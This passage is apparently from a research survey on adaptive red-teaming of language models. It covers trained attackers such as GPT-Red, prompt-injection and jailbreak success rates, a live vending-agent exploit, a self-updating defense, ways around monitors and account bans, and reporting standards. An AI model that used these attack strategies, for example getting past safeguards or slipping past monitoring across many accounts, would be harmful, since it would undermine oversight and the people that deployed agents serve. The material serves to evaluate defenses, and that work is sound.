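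Wen and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee. The proof assumes that the defender gives the best possible reply to every possible attack, that unsafe replies have negative reward, and that a reply with a reward of at least zero, such as a refusal, is always available. The defender then never gives an unsafe reply, because a refusal would have been better. The proof is correct, but its first assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion. In training, the defender sees only the attacks that the current attacker writes, and it can respond perfectly to those while failing on others. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a defender is generally intractable, and present their algorithm as an approximation. They report safer models with no loss of helpfulness, although the main safety judge in their evaluation is the same model that supplied the training reward.

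### GPT-Red

The largest published experiment of this kind is OpenAI's GPT‑Red, from July 2026. It mainly targets prompt injection, and OpenAI says it has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computing power as for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

GPT‑Red has a computer terminal and a tool for querying the defender. In each task it receives a goal, such as getting an agent to send private data to an outside address, and one place to put text, such as an email body or a web page. It writes an attack, runs the defender on it, studies the result and revises. Only the final version counts towards its reward, which is zero if that version breaks the rules of the scenario, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and finishing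 the user's task.

GPT‑Red adapts between attempts, but its final output is usually a fixed text tailored to one defender. It often has access to more information than a customer would, including the defender's full record of actions and its output probabilities.

OpenAI tested whether revising one attack in light of the results works better than writing independent attacks. The attacker was a model with no refusal training and no special training in attacking. For the same number of queries, revision succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries. This is some of the better evidence that feedback helps an attacker beyond the benefit of extra tries. However, the feedback can include judges' assessments and probabilities as well as the target's replies, so it isn't clear how much the replies alone contributed.

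In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. OpenAI reports that training only the attacker made it stronger against the defender it trained on, weaker against others and more likely to collapse.

One of OpenAI's experiments resembles the replay test proposed in the last section. OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many transferred poorly, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit differences between defenders. However, an attack selected because it worked once will tend to do worse on a second trial, even against the same model. The attacker had also trained against all nine defenders, so it may have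 learned to recognise them without being able to work out the weaknesses of a new one.

The best-known result comes from a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, with scenarios GPT‑Red had not trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this gap comes from being able to query the defender before attacking. GPT-5.5 without the extra training did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and considerably better when it could query the defender first. GPT‑Red did better still, even with the same number of queries. OpenAI adds that people may find kinds of attack that GPT‑Red would not consider.

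GPT‑Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows fairly clearly what that training added. OpenAI had both models attack a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten new data-theft scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped progressing while GPT‑Red continued to succeed on harder ones. With only ten scenarios, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result fits the earlier finding that general ability alone doesn't make a model a strong attacker.

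OpenAI also tried GPT‑Red on a working system, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT‑Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation of it before attacking the live version. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, and most attackers would not have such a good simulation.

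### Robust to injections, or robust to GPT-Red

OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. By OpenAI's account, GPT‑Red had finished its own training by then, so its weights never adjusted to GPT-5.6. OpenAI then reported that only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

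The 0.05% success rate is an average over all of GPT‑Red's attempts in environments held out of training. Exploratory attempts count as failures, so the chance of at least one success per scenario is higher. More importantly, the low rate could mean that GPT-5.6 has become robust to prompt injection in general, or that it has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT‑Red tends to write.

GPT‑Red's 0.05% success rate against GPT-5.6 is an average, so it doesn't show whether some kinds of attack still work much more often. Every kind might succeed 0.05% of the time. The average would be the same if 99.9% of the attacks were of kinds that GPT-5.6 now always resists and the remaining 0.1% were of a kind that works half the time. An attacker that could keep learning would make little progress in the first case, but in the second it could eventually succeed half the time by relying on the kind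 that works.

OpenAI's other tests help somewhat:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Adapted to GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑Red, direct injections | Yes, with frozen weights | 0.05% per query |
| GPT‑Red, indirect injections in the contest replica | Yes, with frozen weights | Below 4% |
| GPT‑Red's strongest attacks, and whole areas of use, held out of training | No | 11% to just under 50% |
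| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | No | 0% |

The human attacks are the best evidence for general robustness, since people wrote them independently of GPT‑Red. But they are a fixed set from the previous year, written against earlier models. The held-out tests also show that the training generalised, because GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of some very strong attacks it had never seen. They equally show that 0.05% is a poor guide to what happens when the attacks are stronger or the setting is new. (OpenAI notes that errors in the scoring keep any model from a perfect result on some of these tests.)

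The robustness did not extend far beyond prompt injection. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against multi-turn jailbreak attackers that adapt to its replies. OpenAI calls these results directional, but they suggest that training against GPT‑Red did not make the model generally difficult to manipulate.

The strongest evidence for the narrower reading comes from outside OpenAI. Yin and colleagues' small attacker succeeded on nearly one in five single attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra, a cheaper model than Sol. Both the model and the tasks differed from those in OpenAI's tests of Sol. Still, Terra doesn't seem much weaker than Sol, since it resisted 94.6% of the injections in one of OpenAI's older fixed tests and Sol resisted 91.0%. If Terra had the same training on GPT-Red's attacks as Sol, an attacker far smaller than GPT-Red found weaknesses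 that this training didn't fix.

A direct test would be to train new attackers against GPT-5.6 Sol in several independent runs, starting from a different base model so that they don't inherit GPT‑Red's habits. If they succeeded quickly, that would mean GPT-5.6 had mostly learned to resist GPT‑Red. If they still failed after extensive training, while the same training produced strong attackers against GPT-5.5, that would be good evidence of general robustness.

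The comparison with GPT-5.5 is necessary because the attackers might fail for lack of reward, as Yin and colleagues' attacker did when it trained directly against Terra. A new attacker would probably start with a success rate below 0.05%, and even at 0.05%, only about 3% of groups of 64 attempts would contain a success.

OpenAI has since repeated the process with a newer model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT‑Red-style training raised the model's resistance to GPT‑Red's indirect injections from 96.23% to 99.79%, and the model now resists 99.99% of the direct ones. These scores are close to the maximum, and the test attacks still come from the same family of attackers used in training.

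The security company Gray Swan provided a more independent check with 1,810 fixed attacks selected from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards enabled. Sol's figure implies an average success rate of at least 2% per attempt, which is similar to GPT‑Red's rate for indirect injections and far above the headline 0.05%. The results suggest that Astra made real progress, but that neither model is close to immune.

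OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. It reports that in tests Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and describes as quite different from the ones it used. This is better evidence of generalisation than another test with GPT‑Red would be. But SEMA, an attacker trained directly against Astra, succeeded on most HarmBench requests within ten tries. An existing attacker, even one held out of training, is evidently a weaker test than a new one trained against the finished model.

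### A defence that learns after release

All these defenders stop learning when their training ends. *Self-Evolving Defense* (SED) keeps learning during use without changing the model's weights. After each conversation, a judge decides whether the model did something harmful. If it did, SED writes a short policy based on the failure, describing when the policy applies, which warning signs to look for and how to respond. SED groups related policies under more general ones. When a new request arrives, SED adds up to three policies with the most similar text to the system prompt, along with the general policies above them.

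*Self-Evolving Defense* tests this against two adaptive jailbreak attackers on HarmBench requests. The third column shows the lowest success rate that any of four other defences achieved:

| Target and attacker | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
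| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The gains on DeepSeek are large, but SED's lead over the best alternative is small in three of the other four rows. Writing general policies clearly helped. On DeepSeek, reminding the model of earlier successful attacks lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate to 42.3%, and turning those attacks into organised policies lowered it to 17.8%.

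Most of SED's benefit may come from what it learns early. In one run of X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% when SED stopped learning after 100 requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning. SED's memory started empty for each benchmark and filled with failures from that benchmark, so later requests were probably more like earlier ones than they would be in real use.

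SED also learns only from successful attacks that its judge detects. In these experiments the judge was the same model as the target, so a jailbreak could mislead both and never be recorded in SED's memory. False alarms from the judge make the model too cautious. On harmless tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, performance fell from 66.9% without SED to 63.1% when SED kept learning, partly because the judge marked some legitimate tasks as harmful and SED then wrote policies against similar ones.

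Neither of the attackers was trained by reinforcement learning. AutoDAN-Turbo accumulates a library of strategies, and X-Teaming searches for plans and revises its messages, but the weights of their underlying models don't change. A trained attacker might struggle against SED, because each success could produce a policy that blocks similar attempts before the attacker has learned much from it. But an attacker with its own copy of the system could freeze the memory or reset it after every attempt. It might then learn to write requests that don't resemble the stored policies, so that SED never retrieves the right ones. *Self-Evolving Defense* acknowledges a similar limitation, that its policies may not cover attacks that differ greatly from past failures, and reinforcement learning would reward an attacker for finding such attacks.

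## What a red team can conclude from an adaptive attack

If a developer trains an attacker against a defence such as SED and the attacker succeeds, the defence has a weakness, which refutes any claim that it is robust. If the attacker fails, the developer knows only that this attacker, with this access and budget, did not find a weakness. Other attacks that nobody tried could still work.

### What a success proves

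A tester has to check which model carried out a successful attack. In a cybersecurity test at Anthropic, outside experts tried to get protected models to carry out complete attacks in a simulated environment. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* that the experts claimed 11 successes. In nine of them, a helper model with weak safeguards or none had written or run the attack code. Those nine cases show what someone with two models can do, which a developer may well care about, but they don't show that the protected model would have carried out the whole attack.

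A genuine success may also matter little. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that rates them by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easily someone could find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. This jailbreak would have been severe before any other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. An attack success rate would count it as one success in both cases.

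But attackers can improve a weak jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers used an automated system to refine a less effective jailbreak into a universal one, which works across many different harmful requests.

### What a failure leaves open

If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

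p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Shah and colleagues' attacker made 3,400 tries against each defended model and never succeeded against two models with activation consistency training. For each of those two models, the 95% upper bound on its success rate per try is about 0.09%.

The tries were not fully independent, because the attacker made 40 at each of 85 requests and read its earlier attempts as it went. If all 40 tries at a request had to succeed or fail together, there would be only 85 independent trials and the bound would be 3.5%. The right figure is probably between that and the bound for fully independent tries. It applies only to that policy on requests like those. It doesn't even cover the same starting model after different training, as Yin and colleagues' failed and successful training runs against GPT-5.6-Terra showed.

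A low success rate per try is also less reassuring than it sounds. Here is what happens at 0.05%, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT‑Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, if the tries are independent:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 3,400 | 82% |
| 6,000 | 95% |

A test of 3,400 tries would therefore have an 18% chance of missing this weakness. A developer who wants a 95% chance of finding it needs about 6,000 tries.

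More testers can also find what earlier ones missed. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype set of filters withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak. In a later public challenge with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The two results may be consistent, because the prototype refused a great many harmless requests and Anthropic had since developed a less restrictive version. Even so, the earlier testers' failure would have been a poor guide to what the public would find.

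### What a live service withholds

In a laboratory, an attacker usually gets a score after every try, as many queries as the budget allows, a target that stays the same, and no penalty for failing. Someone attacking a live service can't count on any of these.

A customer who gets a refusal has to guess how close the attempt came to succeeding. The outside testers of GPT-5.6 had much more information, since they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have the labels. The target may also change while the attacker is still learning, and a patch can undo the attacker's progress overnight. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards lists a bug bounty and a rapid-response process alongside its classifiers.

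Rate limits slow an attacker down without changing the odds of each try. At 100 messages a day, the 1,000 tries in the table take ten days. Bans matter more, because they can end the attack. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed try leads to a ban with probability *b*. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With *p* at 0.05% and *b* at 1%, this is 4.8%. An attacker with 50 accounts still has a 91% chance of succeeding with at least one. If the developer can link the accounts and bans them all at the first offence, the chance falls back to 4.8%. Monitoring across conversations could help most here. It might also detect an attacker who splits a harmful task into pieces that look harmless separately.

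Bans do little against an attacker who needs few tries. If *b* is still 1%, a policy trained elsewhere that succeeds 20% of the time on a new target has a 96% chance of succeeding before a ban. Account enforcement therefore works much better against someone who has to search on the live service than against someone who arrives with a finished attacker that transfers well.

These calculations depend on *b*, and public evidence about it is lacking. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, accounts that reach a risk threshold may go to automated and sometimes manual review, and OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban them. The card doesn't report how many attempts attackers typically make before OpenAI acts, or how many return under another name. It does report that the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the risky biology cases in a difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.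 These rates aren't estimates of *b*, because a flag need not lead to a ban and attackers can learn to write messages that the monitor misses. OpenAI also calls account enforcement a coarse tool, because it will catch some people doing legitimate security work.

### Static and adaptive attacks on the same models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used the HackAgent testing software to compare several kinds of attack on recent models. The revised version tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open models that no longer refuse harmful tasks, and none had been trained by reinforcement learning to attack other models.

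| Attack | Reads replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR), on some requests only | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The static figures count each of six templates as a separate attempt, while a whole tree search counts as one, which makes the gap between the two methods look larger than it is. But even if every static success against Opus 4.8 had been on a different request, the six templates together would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests. A developer who tested only with these templates would have missed almost all of the vulnerability that tree search exposed.

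It is less clear how much the successful attacks gained from reading the target's replies. About half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step. In the original design of this attack, the attacker writes its first messages before seeing any reply, so those successes probably needed no feedback. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite did nearly as well as the full search. Much of the gap between static and adaptive attacks may therefore come from having a capable model write new messages for each request instead of using old templates.

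The success rates also depend heavily on the judges. A scorer first flagged possible successes during each attack. Five models from different companies then judged the flagged replies, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed. Depending on the attack and the target, the panel rejected between 6% and 85% of what the scorer had flagged. Pooling the tree search and the persuasive rewrites gives these rates:

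| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule and much stronger under the strictest. The drop from requiring four judges to requiring five is mostly due to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed 20% of the flagged replies, while the other four confirmed 58 to 67%. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported a success rate of about 11% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. One of those judges confirmed nearly everything, so a reply usually needed only one more vote to count as a success. Both versions can miss successes, because the judges saw only the replies that the first scorer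 flagged.

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and had the highest success rate under the main rule. But it faced a newer attacker model than the other two, and Franco considers the direction of the difference reliable, but not its size.

Empty replies also complicate the comparison, because Fable 5 returned them to 44% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to only 9%. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about 10% of the time against both models. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack comes largely from declining to engage. An attacker gets nothing from an empty reply, however, so someone testing the whole system should still count it as a successful defence. The requests that Fable 5 answered may also have been the easier ones to jailbreak.

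The study tested the models without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a production service. Its percentages are therefore evidence about the models when accessed through a particular interface, and Franco expects real attackers to succeed less often.

### People, search and Claude as the attacker

Human testers and automated search are the main alternatives to a trained policy. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. People succeeded in all 29, while the search attack succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario.

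The 100% is the combined result of many people. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, whereas the search had a single run. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues add that the search would probably benefit from restarts. The search missed weaknesses that people could find, but the comparison doesn't show that a typical tester is better than the search. It also didn't include a trained policy.

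Success rates per submission from the same competition are even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Participants varied widely in skill and did not all attempt the same scenarios, so the rate depends partly on who was submitting.

By late 2026, automated attackers had become much stronger. Anvil, which Anthropic announced in November, is a system that uses Claude "to autonomously search for jailbreaks", as Skye and Eam (2026) put it in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. It relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning. Many independent sessions probe a target in parallel, changing their requests in response to its replies, and researchers can suggest starting strategies. 智东西 gives these comparisons with human testers:

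| Test | People | Anvil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology: 8 questions against 3 generations of classifier | Matched Anvil's severity in 1 of 24 pairings | Found a more severe jailbreak in the other 23 |
| Cybersecurity: 24 pairings of task and model | 2 valid successes in 22 attempted | 24 successes |
| Extracting hidden reasoning | First serious leak after about 102,200 requests | First serious leak after 435 requests |

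The article's headline, that Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests, comes from the last row. That ratio compares each side's first success, which is a very noisy measurement. Even if each side had a constant chance of success per request, a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil was very likely faster, but 235 is close to meaningless as an estimate of how much faster. A more informative result is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the people needed for their first leak.

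Part of Anvil's lead over the human testers may also come from its access to the classifiers' scores, if the testers didn't have them. An outside attacker wouldn't see these scores. Anthropic's previous system lacked tools for probing them, and in another test it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with Anvil's 118 on a similar budget.

An outsider would struggle to copy the method on a live service. Most cybersecurity tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the target's safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. On the hardest benchmark, Anvil sent an average of about 2,800 messages per task. An account with a 0.1% risk of a ban on each message would have only a 6% chance of lasting that long. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% at the first request. Attackers can avoid that obstacle by using an open model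 without refusal training, as Franco did, though it may be less capable.

People still found strategies that Anvil missed. When Claude sorted samples of the human attacks and Anvil's attacks into 54 strategies, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, so it was generally better at carrying out a strategy that both had found. But its sample lacked a third of the strategies, which is a good reason not to treat Anvil's failure as evidence that people would fail too.

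Anthropic also used Anvil to measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. For Opus 5.5, the number of requests needed before half of the test sessions produced a serious leak of hidden reasoning rose from 2,631 to 9,003 as the classifiers improved. This count is more useful than a yes-or-no result because it lets a red team compare defences even when all of them eventually fail.

Comparing such tests with real traffic is rarer and more valuable. As the classifiers improved, the share of replayed attacks they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In actual traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. The measures aren't identical, but someone who saw only the replay results would have thought the problem was nearly solved on both models. Anthropic made other changes in the same period, so the improvement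 can't be credited entirely to Anvil.

Unlike search or an agent like Anvil, a trained policy requires most of its work up front, during training. Suppose training takes 20,000 messages, after which the policy needs 10 per request, while a search needs 60 per request and no training. After 400 requests, the policy has used fewer messages in total. That is a considerable advantage for a developer who tests every new version of a model on thousands of requests. Search is better for an attacker who wants one answer, unless somebody else has already trained the policy.

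### 700,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is about a month of continuous work for 1,000 A100s. The methods included optimisation, reinforcement learning and search at run time. OpenAI gives only the total, so the share used for trained attackers is unknown.

OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

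By then, the test had become static because OpenAI had used the jailbreak to improve the safeguards. The 0% shows that OpenAI fixed this weakness, but not that the search would now find nothing. According to the same system card, the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block those jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

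The institute had access to the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' labels, so its speed can't be used to estimate how long an ordinary customer would need. But its speed does show that the amount of compute used is a poor predictor of what a skilled tester with good access will find. GPU-hours measure how much compute a developer used, whether for a broad search or for repeating one bad idea many times.

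### What a report has to state

An attack success rate has little meaning without the conditions that produced it. The table lists what a report should state and how much each item can matter:

| What to state | How much it can matter |
| --- | --- |
| Access: replies, scores, probabilities or weights, and knowledge of the defence | The search attack on MELON went from 76% to 95% when it knew the defence |
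| Training targets | SEMA-Auto succeeded on under 5% of AdvBench requests against GPT-5.4 after training on another model, and on 76.9% after training on GPT-5.4 |
| Queries in training and at run time | Plain GRPO trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra produced no successes, so a large budget can still yield a weak attacker |
| Tries per request, and messages per try | Yin and colleagues' best attacker went from 18.3% with one try to 45.0% with ten |
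| Judge, threshold and any role in training | Opus 4.8 ranged from 1.37% to 10.39% as Franco changed how many judges had to agree |
| Which requests, models and defences were new to the attacker | One of Shah and colleagues' attackers broke 67% of the requests it had practised on and 6% of new ones |

For example, Shah and colleagues report 0% for Qwen3-8B with activation consistency training, along with the attacker's access, its training budget, the number of tries per request and the judge. Without these details, a reader couldn't tell which attackers the test leaves out.

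The report also needs a resampling baseline, the measured success rate from resending a fixed message as many times as the attacker sent messages. An adaptive attacker that breaks 87% of requests in 40 single-message tries does no better than a fixed message with an independent 5% chance of success per try. If the baseline breaks only 30% of requests, repetition can't account for the other 57 points.
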